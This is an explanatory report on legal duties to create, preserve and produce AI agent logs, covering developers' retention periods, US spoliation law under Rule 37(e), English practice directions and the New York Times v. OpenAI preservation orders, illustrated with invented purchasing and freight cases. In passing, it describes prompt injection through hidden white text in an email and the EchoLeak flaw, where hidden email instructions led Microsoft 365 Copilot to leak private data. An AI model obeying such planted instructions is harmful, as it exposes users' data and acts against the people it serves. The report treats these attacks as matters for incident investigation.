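# Record-keeping duties for operators of AI agents when incidents are investigated

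## What an agent leaves behind, and who holds it

An AI agent is a system, built on an AI model, that takes actions such as sending emails, running code or placing orders with little human direction. Its operator is the business or public body that uses it; many laws call this party the deployer. When an agent causes harm, investigators and courts have to work out what happened from records of what people told the agent to do, what material it received and what it did next. Record-keeping duties are the legal rules on whether anyone must create those records, how long they must be kept and who may demand to see them. Courts developed many of these rules for paper files and later extended them to email and databases.

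A dispute over an email usually involves two companies, each with its own copy, but an agent's run involves more parties. The developer trains the model and usually runs it for operators on its own servers. The scaffold is the software that feeds the model context and carries out its actions, and an operator may write it or rent it from a vendor. The model uses the scaffold to reach outside programs such as databases and browsers, and each request to one of them, together with the reply, is a tool call. A transcript is the ordered record of what the model received and produced in one run, and quite possibly no single company holds a complete one.

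*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a run into inputs, an execution loop and outputs. The inputs are the task, the scaffold's configuration and any standing instructions to the model. In the loop, the model reasons, calls a tool and takes in the result, then repeats the process for anywhere from a handful of steps to thousands. The final result shows what the agent achieved, but only the log shows how and why. The paper is about benchmark tests, where the people asking the questions also set up the run. Even there, according to the paper, it can take real work to piece together the agent's full input, because the test, the scaffold and the company serving the model each supply part of it. In a commercial run, there are also separate contracts and competing interests.

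### A purchasing agent at night

In an invented case, a manufacturer of refrigeration units buys copper tubing at $9.50 a kilogram under a yearly contract that requires thirty days' notice of any price rise. It rents a purchasing agent from a software vendor, whose scaffold calls a model on the model developer's servers. At 11:40 one night, the tubing supplier emails a new price of $11.20. By 11:52, the agent has changed the price in the purchasing database and ordered 40 tonnes, about five months' supply, for $448,000. Nobody at the manufacturer notices until morning, after the supplier's early shift has started cutting tube.

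Some of the evidence predates the email. It includes the manufacturer's instructions to avoid shortages and the vendor's system prompt, a standing text that the scaffold places ahead of every request, which contained instructions on how to treat contracts. A permissions file gave the agent write access to the price table and let it order up to $500,000 without a person's approval. The vendor had also chosen the model version and settings, such as the model's reasoning effort. The manufacturer can read its own instructions and probably the permissions, but the vendor holds the rest and may regard the system prompt as a trade secret.

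These records have no expiry date, but they are lost when somebody edits them. Somebody usually does after an incident, because the obvious response is to fix the prompt and lower the spending limit. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep change logs for each model version and for the scaffold, so that investigators can tell whether a recent update introduced the problem. Running the same model again also requires the model state, which includes the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), the version, the settings and the context the model held. For most commercial models, only the developer has the weights, so once it withdraws an old version, nobody else can restore it.

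The email exists in at least three forms. The supplier has the sent copy, and the manufacturer's mail host has the received copy. The scaffold converted the received copy to plain text and passed that text to the model, so only the converted text shows what the model received. The difference matters if the email carried instructions in white type that no human reader would notice, an attack known as prompt injection. Both mail copies may last for years, but the converted text lasts only as long as the vendor's or the developer's logs.

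Next the agent searched the contract files and got back a few passages. A log of the search and its results would show whether the notice clause was among them. Repeating the search a month later might return different passages, since someone may have replaced the contract or reorganised the files. For the same reason, Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep details of a tool's state before, during and after the agent used it, as well as the calls to it.

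The model then reasoned about what to do, but the operator cannot see its raw chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers, states that no setting returns the raw text. Customers can request a summary written by a different model. By default, Anthropic's newer models return an empty field and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The customer's software sends that copy back with later requests, and Anthropic's server decrypts it. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and, when storage is off, gives customers encrypted reasoning items to send back in the same way. The vendor in the tubing case may therefore have saved, in its own logs, an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning about the notice clause that neither it nor the manufacturer can read. If the developer has since deleted its own logs, that copy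 could be the only one left.

The actions leave more ordinary traces. When the agent changed the price, the scaffold could log the tool call and the database could log the old and new values. When it placed the order, the supplier's ordering portal recorded the time, the account and the quantity. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visibility into AI Agents* that a tool provider knows only about its own part of the run, while the deployer generally has access to all the outputs. The deployer could in principle see the inputs too, but may choose not to collect them to respect users' privacy. The portal's record can prove that an order for 40 tonnes arrived at 11:52, but it can't prove anything about the email.

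Two records in this run concern events that did not happen. The order was under the $500,000 limit, so the scaffold did not request approval, and any filters the vendor and the developer run on incoming text and outgoing actions blocked nothing. Unless the scaffold logged that it applied the spending rule and found no approval necessary, the manufacturer cannot later tell whether the check passed or never ran.

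The working material (temporary files, browser sessions and cached context) has the shortest life, and some of it would be gone before the manufacturer's buyers arrived at work. OpenAI deletes the data in its hosted containers, the temporary computers on which an agent runs code, when the container expires. It keeps some responses for about ten minutes, long enough for the customer's software to collect them, and deletes cached context within 24 hours.

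### How long developers keep their copies

A scaffold typically resends the whole conversation with each request, so the developer's servers receive a nearly full transcript, without whatever the scaffold did on its own. The developer's copy is therefore a natural place to look when the operator or vendor kept nothing, but the published retention periods are short. The periods in the table come from OpenAI's data documentation, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and *API and data retention*, Google's *Abuse monitoring* and *Data logging and sharing*, and the abuse-monitoring terms for Google's cloud platform. They are current as of late 2026, except for Google's 55-day monitoring rule, which comes from a February copy.

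| Service | Record | Normal life |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Prompts and responses in abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI API | Stored responses (the default on its main interface) | At least 30 days |
| OpenAI API | Saved conversations; data of hosted agents | Until deleted |
| Anthropic API | Inputs and outputs | Deleted within 30 days |
| Anthropic API | Inputs and outputs that safety filters flag | Up to 2 years |
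| Anthropic API | Safety filters' scores for flagged chats | Up to 7 years |
| Anthropic Managed Agents | Session transcripts | Until the customer deletes them |
| Google Gemini API | Prompts, context and outputs for abuse monitoring | 55 days |
| Google Gemini API | The customer's own logs | At most 55 days by default; the customer can shorten this or switch logging off |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Prompts that filters flag | Up to 90 days |
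| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" models from Anthropic and OpenAI | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |

These periods are mostly maximums, so an operator cannot count on records being kept that long. Anthropic promises to delete API inputs and outputs within 30 days, but according to its developer documentation, it retains no conversation content by default, except for its most capable models. Contracts can also change what is kept. Google exempts customers with a Cloud Master Agreement from the 90-day logging of flagged prompts. The developer may hold nothing if another company runs the model. Microsoft, for example, hosts OpenAI's models on its own cloud and does not make customers' prompts and outputs available to OpenAI. The stored message history is in the customer's own account, and Microsoft may keep a sample of flagged material for human review.

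Developers chose these periods mainly to catch abuse. The long ones apply to material that a safety filter flags as possible misuse. An overpriced order for copper tubing looks like ordinary business, so the manufacturer's transcript would fall into the shortest category. It could be deleted before a supplier's lawyer writes the first letter, which could easily take more than a month. Agents that the developer hosts are the main exception, because their transcripts stay until the customer removes them. Anthropic's Compliance API, through which businesses retrieve records of their staff's use, keeps transcripts for six years by default when sessions run in Anthropic's apps on users' own machines.

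Some operators arrange for zero data retention, under which the developer does not store prompts and outputs after processing them, subject to exceptions. OpenAI offers this to approved API customers and describes it in nearly those terms in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The exceptions are considerable. OpenAI still retains images that its scanner flags as possible child abuse material. Features that depend on memory, such as saved conversations and hosted agents, still store their data. Anything the agent sends to an outside tool server falls under that server's own policy. Even under a zero data retention agreement, Anthropic may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years. It also retains its safety filters' results, so a developer could have a filter's result without the text that triggered it. On Google's cloud, the customer must take specific steps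 in several areas before zero data retention takes full effect, according to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

In 2026 the two largest independent developers took different approaches to data retention, then moved closer together. Anthropic began to require 30-day retention with its Fable 5 model, arguing that sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, where checks on single requests miss it. In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI had responded with a system that would automatically monitor related requests, while the content stayed on the customer's infrastructure or was encrypted under the customer's keys. OpenAI would see only the category and severity of an alert. In September, Anthropic announced a similar design in *Developing Enterprise Frontier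 Safeguards with our customers*, with activity data held in the customer's own cloud account. Until that system is ready, Anthropic lets eligible customers use zero data retention with its Fable models for internal business applications.

The shift changes whom accident investigators ask for monitoring records. Under these designs, a large operator holds the records itself, under its own keys and access rules. This helps availability, because a known party to the dispute has the data, but that party may also have something to hide.

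### Four duties and two kinds of question

"Keeping logs" can involve four separate duties, and a company may meet one and fail another. A duty to make a record applies before anything has gone wrong. An example is a rule that the scaffold must log every tool call. A duty to preserve applies to records that already exist and, in US courts, starts once a lawsuit is reasonably expected. Someone then has to stop the routine deletion. If the vendor never logged the agent's contract search, there is no record of it to preserve. A duty to keep records trustworthy requires being able to show that a log is complete and unaltered. A duty to hand over records requires producing them when a regulator or an opponent in court is entitled to them, and it generally covers only what a party has or can get.

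The distinction matters when a developer stores nothing under a zero data retention agreement. If the agreement was made long before the tubing order and no law required a record, the developer has probably breached no duty to preserve. A manufacturer that turns on zero data retention a week after the supplier's lawyer writes is in a much worse position, even though the same data may be missing.

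What the records need to show also depends on who is asking. An investigator wants to find the cause and prevent a repeat. Ezell and colleagues sort causes into system factors, such as training, the system prompt and the scaffold; contextual factors, such as the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered; and cognitive errors, meaning observable failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly. An investigator can list several for one incident. Hidden text in the supplier's email would be a contextual factor, the scaffold's failure to remove it would be a system factor, and the model's failure to follow the notice clause would be a cognitive error.

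Ezell and colleagues use the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant that researchers reported in 2025. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make the underlying model reveal private data. Public advisories described the attack, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. But Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information alone whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's own or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, they wanted the activity logs, the reasoning traces and the change logs for Microsoft's defences.

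A claimant has a narrower job than an investigator, and often a harder one. If the manufacturer sues the vendor, it must generally prove carelessness or a defect in the product, that this caused the loss, and the size of the loss. Calculating the loss is mostly arithmetic. At the old price the same 40 tonnes would have cost $380,000, so the increase alone came to $68,000. The records matter most for proving causation. Suppose the vendor carelessly let hidden text through, but the contract search never returned the notice clause and the model would also have accepted the new price from an email without hidden text. A better filter would then have changed nothing, and the claim against the vendor for that failing would fail. An investigator could report both weaknesses, but the manufacturer has to show that the one it is suing over probably made the difference, using logs that the vendor and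 the developer hold.

The supplier is better placed if the manufacturer refuses to pay. It has the order in its own portal, and its claim may depend little on why the agent sent the order.

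## Spoliation law: when records must be preserved and what follows if they are lost

The manufacturer in the tubing case needs logs that the vendor or the developer may delete within a month. Lawyers call it spoliation when a company loses, destroys or alters evidence it should have kept, and judges have penalised it for centuries. In US federal courts, the penalties for losing electronic records now come mainly from Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which took its present form on 1 December 2015. e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)* reprints the rule with the drafting committee's explanatory notes.

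A judge can act under the rule only if four conditions hold, however useful the missing log would have been. First, a party must have had a duty to preserve the information because a lawsuit was under way or expected. Second, the information must be lost, and third, the loss must have happened because that party did not take reasonable steps to keep it. Fourth, it must be impossible to restore or replace the information through further discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side hands over relevant material. The rule covers only electronically stored information, so older case law still governs the loss of a wrecked car or a paper notebook.

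### When the duty begins

The duty to preserve records starts once a party reasonably anticipates a lawsuit. Judges developed this duty, and Rule 37(e) leaves it in place rather than creating a new one, according to Grimm (2015), the judge who chaired the subcommittee that drafted the rule.

A subcommittee of the Rules Committee drafted versions of the rule that would have fixed when the duty starts, what it covers and how long it lasts, but gave up because no detailed rule would suit the variety of federal cases. The committee also rejected a proposal to start the duty only when someone files suit, since much of the evidence would be gone by then. Judges therefore decide case by case, long after the event, when the duty began. In its note, the committee cautioned them against hindsight, because a company that gets an early warning often knows little about the lawsuit that will follow.

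The best-known ruling on when the duty to preserve records begins comes from a sex discrimination case. Laura Zubulake, an equities trader, sued the bank UBS, which then could not find several backup tapes of her colleagues' emails. UBS accepted that its duty began by August 2001, when Zubulake filed a charge with the federal employment commission. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC*, Scheindlin (2003) put the start in April, because colleagues had begun labelling emails about Zubulake as privileged legal advice that month, although no lawyer was copied in, and her supervisor admitted that a lawsuit had been at the back of his mind. Scheindlin added that one or two employees' fears of a lawsuit would not normally bind a whole firm, but almost everyone at UBS who dealt with Zubulake had expected her to sue.

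Outside events can make it easier to fix the date when the duty to preserve records begins. *Rule 37(e)* (Joseph, 2015) cites a case in which a supermarket learned, ten days after a customer fell, that the customer had hired a lawyer. The store destroyed its video of the accident anyway, and the judge had little patience with its argument that employees do not always follow policy.

A company may also have to keep records for other reasons, such as a regulation or its own retention policy. According to the committee's note, breaking that obligation does not by itself breach the duty to a future opponent in court. Joseph thinks breaking it can still count against the company. If the company knew of the obligation and usually honoured it, a sudden lapse suggests intent. And if the regulation exists to protect people like the claimant, a court may conclude that a suit by such a person was foreseeable.

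Once the duty begins, a party must keep one copy of each relevant document that already exists or is created later, and it must pay most attention to the "key players" in the dispute. It does not have to keep every email and every backup tape. Scheindlin thought that such a requirement would cripple large companies, which are almost always in litigation. After an agent's mistake, the duty would presumably cover the agent's logs and the messages of the people who configured it.

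### Lost, and beyond replacement

Under Rule 37(e), information is not lost if a copy survives elsewhere. Joseph points out that the rule therefore does not apply even to a party that deletes electronic evidence on purpose, if a third party has another copy. The court may have other powers to punish the attempt. For example, Rule 37(e) would not apply to an operator that wiped its own transcript while the developer still held a copy.

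Most arguments about reasonable steps concern the litigation hold, an instruction to stop deleting material that may be relevant to a dispute. The standard for reasonable steps is objective and does not require perfection. A judge should consider the party's resources and experience with lawsuits, and a party that took sensible precautions is not responsible for records lost to a flood or a failed cloud service. The law firm Kilpatrick's July 2026 guide, *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs*, collects rulings on what a hold must contain. The notice must do more than tell a client to "save everything". It must identify where the data may be and tell people to turn off automatic deletion, and the lawyers must then check that they did.

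Turning off automatic deletion matters most for agents, because hardly anyone deletes an agent's log by hand. K&L Gates' *Preserving AI-Generated ESI in Anticipation of Litigation* (2026) warns that an instruction to employees may achieve nothing if the vendor's settings keep erasing the history. A hold must also last as long as the lawsuit. ACEDS's *Why Every Litigator Should Read Staggers v. Medtronic* (2026) describes a company that put more than 300 people's files on hold within weeks of receiving a suit in 2016, but a routine data migration during a five-year pause in the case still led to sanctions.

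The court then considers whether the lost record can be restored or replaced. In *Hubbard v. Crow*, the unedited version of a podcast was missing, and the judge refused sanctions because the party seeking them had not shown that it could not be restored or replaced (National Law Review, *Rethinking Discovery Obligations for Modern Digital Files*, 2025).

It is less clear how good a substitute for a lost record has to be. Scheindlin and Orr (2014), in *The Adverse Inference Instruction After Revised Rule 37(e)*, criticise a 2013 decision about a roller coaster accident. The ride's owners blamed a passenger's hat for jamming the equipment. The park routinely photographed riders and later deleted the pictures, which were gone when the police and the injured passengers asked for them two days after the accident. The judge refused sanctions, partly because eyewitnesses could testify instead. The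 decision predates the current rule, but under the same reasoning an employee's memory of what an agent was supposed to do could replace the transcript of what it did.

### Cure and punishment

If all four conditions hold, the consequences depend on harm and intent. If the loss has prejudiced the other side, meaning it has damaged that side's ability to make its case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". For example, the judge can let both sides tell the jury about the missing records, or exclude a piece of evidence that a missing record might have contradicted. The committee said these measures should not decide the case, as barring all evidence for a party's only defence would. It left open which side has to prove prejudice, because a party that never saw a record can hardly prove what was in it.

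A judge may impose the severe sanctions only if the party had an "intent to deprive", meaning that it intended to stop its opponent from using the information in the lawsuit. The judge may then presume that the lost information was unfavourable to that party, or tell the jury that it may or must presume so, which lawyers call an adverse inference. The judge may also dismiss the case or enter a default judgment, so that the party loses without a trial on the merits. The opponent need not prove prejudice separately, since a party that destroys a record to keep it out of court probably expected it to hurt its case. Judges can still decline to impose these sanctions, and the committee urged them to decline when the lost information was unimportant.

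The two kinds of consequence differ little in practice when a jury hears the case. Without any finding of intent, a judge may let a lawyer show that a log was lost and may tell jurors to weigh that fact with the rest of the evidence. The judge may not tell them that they can infer from the loss alone that the log was damaging, but some jurors will surely draw that inference on their own.

### Why carelessness stopped being enough

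Until 2015, the penalty for carelessly losing records depended heavily on which federal appeals court covered the region. About half required bad faith for an adverse inference, while some accepted ordinary negligence. The leading decision accepting negligence was *Residential Funding Corporation v. DeGeorge Financial Corp.* (Cabranes 2002). The two companies were suing each other for breach of contract, and Residential Funding said it could not retrieve its emails from the last three months of 1998, the critical period. It handed over the backup tapes three days before the trial, and DeGeorge's technicians found 950,000 emails on them in only four days. The trial judge refused an adverse inference because Residential Funding had not acted in bad faith or with gross negligence, and the jury awarded Residential Funding $96.4 million.

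Cabranes, writing for the appeals court, held that ordinary negligence could be enough and sent the question back. He reasoned that a party that loses its opponent's evidence does the same damage whether it meant to or not, so the party responsible for the loss should bear the risk that the evidence would have been decisive.

Scheindlin applied the negligence standard to UBS a year later and found the bank negligent, and possibly reckless over one employee's tapes. Zubulake still did not get the adverse inference, because a claimant also had to show that the lost emails would probably have helped her case. None of the 68 emails she had picked as the most relevant from a sample that UBS recovered linked her supervisor's dislike of her to gender. UBS did have to pay for questioning four witnesses again. Scheindlin imposed the heavier sanctions in 2004, after it emerged that UBS had failed to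 keep relevant emails despite its lawyers' warnings.

The Rules Committee gave four reasons for rejecting the negligence standard for electronic records. The main one was that a party that destroys a document to keep it out of court probably knows the document is harmful, but a careless party may just as easily lose something that would have helped it. An adverse inference could then sway the trial more than the missing record would have. The committee also thought that electronic records are easy to lose, especially for people without IT departments, so courts would often impose the penalty. It had heard from organisations that spent millions of dollars storing data for lawsuits that might never come. Gross's *A Safe Harbor from Spoliation Sanctions* also traces this cost to the fear of sanctions. Finally, the committee expected that losing one copy of an electronic record would seldom do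 severe harm, because such records tend to exist in several places.

*Residential Funding* itself offers some support for the committee's logic. Of the 4,000 emails that the technicians managed to print, thirty were relevant, and none of those appeared to damage the company that had been slow to produce them.

Scheindlin was among the strongest critics of the change. In a 2013 ruling, summarised by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the judge wrote that punishing only wilful or bad-faith destruction "creates perverse incentives and encourages sloppy behavior". The next year, Scheindlin and Orr also argued that the committee treated the adverse inference as a punishment, when it is better used to make up for missing evidence. In their view, a fine can punish without distorting the trial, while an inference should depend on how much the innocent side has lost. They would require a party that lost relevant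 records it had a duty to keep to prove that the loss did no harm. They also trust juries to hear how a record disappeared and judge what it probably contained. The Texas Supreme Court does not, and warned in 2014 that such evidence can lead juries to decide cases on the parties' conduct in the lawsuit instead of the facts behind it.

Before the amendment took effect, *The False Hope of Proposed Rule 37(e)* argued that large companies would go on keeping too much data, because judges could still read the rule to permit sanctions for mere negligence.

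Some of the committee's reasons apply better to AI agents than others. Losing a log through negligence is still no evidence of what it contained, and the volume of agent logs strengthens the concern about storage costs. The assumption that other copies exist is much weaker, because the only full transcript of an agent's run may be on servers that belong to neither party.

### Day 3 or day 45

Suppose a freight broker lets customers book trucks by chatting with an AI agent. On day 0, a seafood wholesaler in another state books a truck for $90,000 worth of salmon and types that the load must stay below 2°C. The agent books an unrefrigerated truck, and the fish spoils. The wholesaler complains by email on day 3. On day 30, the developer's servers automatically delete the only copy of the transcript. The wholesaler's lawyer writes on day 45. The loss exceeds the $75,000 threshold for federal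 suits between citizens of different states, so the case can go to federal court. The broker produces a booking record with a blank temperature field and argues that nobody asked for refrigeration.

If the broker reasonably anticipated a lawsuit on day 3, it had 27 days to stop the log from being deleted on day 30. If it had no reason to expect one until day 45, the log was already gone when the duty to preserve it began, and Rule 37(e) does not apply.

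| What the broker did | Duty began on day 3 | Duty began on day 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Forgot about the log | The judge may cure any prejudice to the wholesaler, but may not order an adverse inference | No remedy under the rule |
| Asked the developer in good time to keep the log, but the developer deleted it anyway | Probably no remedy, because the broker took reasonable steps | Does not arise |
| Let the deletion run so that the wholesaler could not use the log | Adverse inference or default judgment possible | Does not arise |

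No cases fall in the bottom right cell. A broker that let the log disappear to weaken the wholesaler's lawsuit must have been expecting a lawsuit, so its duty to preserve the log had already begun.

The judge's choice of date would depend largely on the wording of the first email and on what the broker's staff did with it. Freight companies receive messages like "The fish arrived warm, please call us" every week, and most such complaints end in a credit note. If each of them triggered a hold, the broker would have to keep nearly everything. Day 3 would be much more likely if the sender put the loss at $90,000 and blamed the broker. It would also be more likely if a manager forwarded the complaint to the insurer on day 4 or began marking messages about it as privileged, because the broker's position would then be hard to distinguish from that of UBS in April 2001.

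Suppose the judge chooses day 3 and finds that the broker simply forgot to save the transcript. The wholesaler can testify about what it typed, and the broker will argue that this testimony replaces the transcript. A judge who disagrees could exclude the blank temperature field from evidence, since the transcript might have contradicted it, but still let the broker defend itself in other ways. Under *Residential Funding*, the wholesaler could also have sought an adverse inference for the same lapse if it had some evidence that the transcript would have supported its story.

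If the wholesaler had emailed the broker on day 3 to say that it held the broker liable and to ask the broker to keep the agent's transcript, there would have been little doubt about when the duty to preserve began.

### Logs on another company's servers

The broker might reply that it never had the transcript, which was on the developer's servers. That defense works only if the transcript was also outside the broker's control. Under Rule 34, a party must produce material in its "possession, custody, or control". Every federal court treats a legal right to obtain a record as control, and some also accept the practical ability to get it. Subject to Inquiry, a blog by the law firm McGuireWoods, said in August 2026 that a court may well find that a customer controls data held by an AI vendor if the contract lets the customer export it or the customer can ask the vendor to suspend deletion. The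 blog also notes that courts might be more lenient with a company that licenses an AI tool than with one that built it.

In older cases, courts have treated parties as having control over records that another company held. Joseph describes a company that emerged from bankruptcy as two businesses. One kept the liability for an existing lawsuit, and the other kept the computers, then wiped much of the data in an upgrade. The court gave an adverse inference against the business facing the lawsuit, partly because the separation agreement entitled it to access the data. In another case, a party stopped paying the firm that stored its records, the firm deleted them, and the court sanctioned the party. An operator that cancels its agent subscription after an accident could likewise be sanctioned if the provider then deletes the records.

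An operator controls a transcript it can download, but not the raw reasoning that a model's developer withholds from customers, so a court could hardly blame the operator for losing that reasoning.

Rule 37(e) does not apply to the developer unless it is a party to the lawsuit. A claimant can write to the developer asking it to keep the log, and it may agree, but a letter alone does not generally create a duty to preserve for a company with no stake in the dispute. Writing to the operator as well is usually safer, since the operator has both a duty to preserve the log and a contract with the developer. After filing suit, the claimant can subpoena the developer under Rule 45, and the developer can object that the demand is too burdensome. The parties must ordinarily meet to plan discovery first, and a 30-day retention period can run out before they do, so the claimant may have to ask the judge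 for permission to serve the subpoena early. If the claimant has a genuine claim against the developer, it can also name the developer as a defendant. A developer that reasonably expects such a claim has its own duty to preserve, whatever the operator does.

### Other courts and the criminal law

Rule 37(e) applies only in federal courts. If the salmon had been worth $50,000, the wholesaler would probably have sued in a state court, where the law can be stricter. New York Appellate Digest's *Sanctions for Negligent Spoliation of Evidence Require a Showing of the Relevance* reports that New York's highest court has held that an adverse inference may be appropriate even for simple negligence, but the claimant then has to show that the lost evidence was relevant.

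Deliberate destruction can also be a crime. Under 18 U.S.C. 1519, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded papers about its client Enron, anyone who knowingly destroys, alters or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison. The statute extends to destruction "in relation to or contemplation of" a federal matter, so an operator that erased its agent's logs to obstruct a federal safety regulator could commit a crime before any investigation began. The statute does not cover carelessness or purely private disputes. Its wording also applies less clearly to an operator that lets an automatic deletion run, even with bad motives, than to one that actively deletes records.

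Lewis Silkin's *The duty to preserve documents* (2026) sets out the rules in England and Wales, where the duty begins once litigation is contemplated. Practice Direction 31B requires lawyers to tell their clients at that point to keep relevant documents, including electronic ones that a retention policy would otherwise delete. The parties could have much the same argument about whether the duty had begun by day 3. Practice Direction 57AD, which governs the Business and Property Courts, is more specific than Rule 37(e). It requires a party to suspend its deletion processes, notify relevant current and former employees in writing, and take reasonable steps to stop third parties from destroying documents they hold on its behalf. An English freight broker would therefore have an express duty to contact the developer, whereas an American one has to infer that duty from case law on control.

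English judges also have more freedom over the consequences, because they have no fixed requirement of intent like the American one. Where lost documents have caused prejudice, they have ordered a party to pay costs, drawn adverse inferences and, in serious cases, struck out claims. In *Provimi France v Stour Bay* (2022), a company permanently deleted potentially relevant documents under its retention policy because an in-house lawyer, unfamiliar with English procedure, had not put a hold in place. The court's decision made clear that in-house lawyers must fully understand what they have to keep. An English claimant can also ask the court to order a non-party to disclose documents, but the order comes too late if the non-party has already deleted them. As of August 2026, Lewis Silkin knew of no English case on preserving records from generative AI.

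### Records that nobody made

All these rules concern records that existed. A broker that had never kept transcripts, and had long had zero data retention with the developer, would have had nothing to preserve, and the wholesaler would be just as badly off as on day 45. This is a realistic possibility because, according to K&L Gates, some AI tools keep a history only in audit logs that the customer has to set up.

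The law may even reward an operator that logs nothing. It avoids paying for storage and litigation holds, and it avoids the risk of sanctions when a hold fails. It also loses evidence that could help it, since a broker without a transcript cannot prove that the wholesaler never mentioned the temperature. But an operator that expects its logs to hurt it more often than they help can lawfully choose not to create them, as long as it decides before any dispute is foreseeable.

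The law is less clear on whether an operator that has not been logging must start once the duty to preserve begins. K&L Gates advises companies to switch logging on where necessary once they anticipate litigation. Records of later runs might well matter, for instance if the agent kept booking the wrong trucks. But Scheindlin's formula covers later documents only if somebody creates them, and Rule 37(e) does not require anyone to create them.

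A statute requiring operators to log their agents' actions would fill this gap and might also strengthen the duty to preserve. Joseph cites a 2013 case in which a federal agency negligently destroyed job interview notes that a regulation required it to keep for a year. The appeals court held that a rejected applicant, as one of the people the regulation protected, was entitled to an adverse inference. Under the present rule, if the notes had been typed on a computer, the applicant would also have to prove that the agency meant to keep them out of court.

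## What courts have done when AI logs and other short-lived records were at stake

The fullest court record on deleted AI logs comes from a copyright dispute. On 27 December 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in federal court in New York, and other news publishers followed. They claim that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT reproduces those articles for users. Users' conversations with ChatGPT, which the lawyers call output logs, are the obvious place to check the second claim.

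OpenAI stored ChatGPT conversations by default, but within 30 days it purged any that a user deleted or held in "Temporary Chat" mode. In January 2024, The New York Times asked OpenAI to preserve the models' output. OpenAI replied in February that keeping everything indefinitely was not feasible. According to OpenAI, the Times then raised no objection for ten months, but the publishers' later filings cite an email the Times sent five days after the reply.

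### The order to stop deleting

In January 2025, the publishers asked Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles evidence disputes in the case, to make OpenAI keep every output log. Wang refused, but asked OpenAI's lawyers whether the company could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted, and what the legal obstacle was, "as opposed to why you would not". By May, OpenAI still had not said whether it would do so without a court order. On 13 May, Wang ordered the company to preserve and segregate all output log data that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user or a privacy law called for deletion (Wang, 2025, *Order*).

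OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, and Wang declined three days after the original order. The disagreement was about sampling. OpenAI held tens of billions of conversations, too many to read, so the two sides planned to study a sample. Losing the deleted chats would affect the result only if they differed from the surviving ones. Wang had raised the case of a user who finds a way around the Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and deletes everything. If many users did that, a sample of the surviving chats would understate the copying. In the second *Order* (2025), Wang invited the parties to propose a way to test whether the chats marked for deletion differed from the rest.

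On 3 June 2025, OpenAI filed an objection with Sidney Stein, the district judge who reviews Wang's rulings. It argued that nobody had produced any evidence of users deleting data to hide their activity, and that the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data would be irrelevant to their claims. It also said that compliance would take months of engineering and break promises to hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI cited *Griffith v. TikTok* (2024), in which a California federal court saw no reason to infer that deleted data differed materially from the sample.

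OpenAI's best argument concerned the API, where business customers cannot select individual logs for deletion under the standard 30-day policy. The theory that users delete logs to hide what they did therefore does not fit these customers. Wang had still kept API data under the order.

Stein rejected the objection on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be infringing copyright. In the written order, quoted in MLex's *US judge declines OpenAI's request to lift chat preservation order* (2025), Stein gave no reasons beyond those stated in court.

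Courts require less to suspend deletion than to punish a loss. A court suspended deletion across one of the world's most popular services on a plausible guess about users' motives, but an adverse inference under Rule 37(e) requires the court to find intent. A claimant who reaches a judge before the logs expire therefore has a much easier task than one who arrives afterwards.

The suspension lasted about four and a half months. According to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, Wang approved an agreement on 9 October 2025 that ended OpenAI's duty to keep new material as of 26 September but required it to retain what it had already set aside. The agreement excluded requests originating from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, to comply with privacy law there. OpenAI also had to keep preserving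 data for selected accounts, which an appendix identified by domain.

Maatman and colleagues advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion for one user, region or product. OpenAI said it would need months to comply with the order as written. Saving the transcript of one bad run is a far smaller job for an operator, but someone has to think of it before the transcript is deleted.

Because the order covered the API, it also applied to data from businesses with no connection to the newspapers. Some of those businesses were presumably running agents. A dispute over what an agent did in July 2025 could therefore depend on a transcript that survives only because of an unrelated copyright suit.

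### Twenty million conversations

Preserving the logs did not give the publishers access to them. The publishers had first asked for ChatGPT's logs in May and June 2024. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the Times demanded 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025. In July the publishers sought 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, with personal details removed, and the publishers accepted but reserved the right to ask for more.

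OpenAI then changed its position and proposed to search the 20 million conversations itself, handing over only those that involved the publishers' work. On 7 November, Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample. National Law Review explains that conversations with no news content could still matter, because OpenAI claims its copying was fair use and they may help to show what the models are for. Wang thought the privacy risk was acceptable once OpenAI had cut tens of billions of logs to 20 million and removed identifying details, with a protective order limiting what the publishers could do with the sample.

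OpenAI asked for reconsideration and lost again in early December, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reported. Its 10 December filing to Stein shows that it was by then also contesting an order to give the same logs to the plaintiffs in a parallel class action. On 5 January 2026, Stein upheld Wang's decision. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes the ruling that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the documents.

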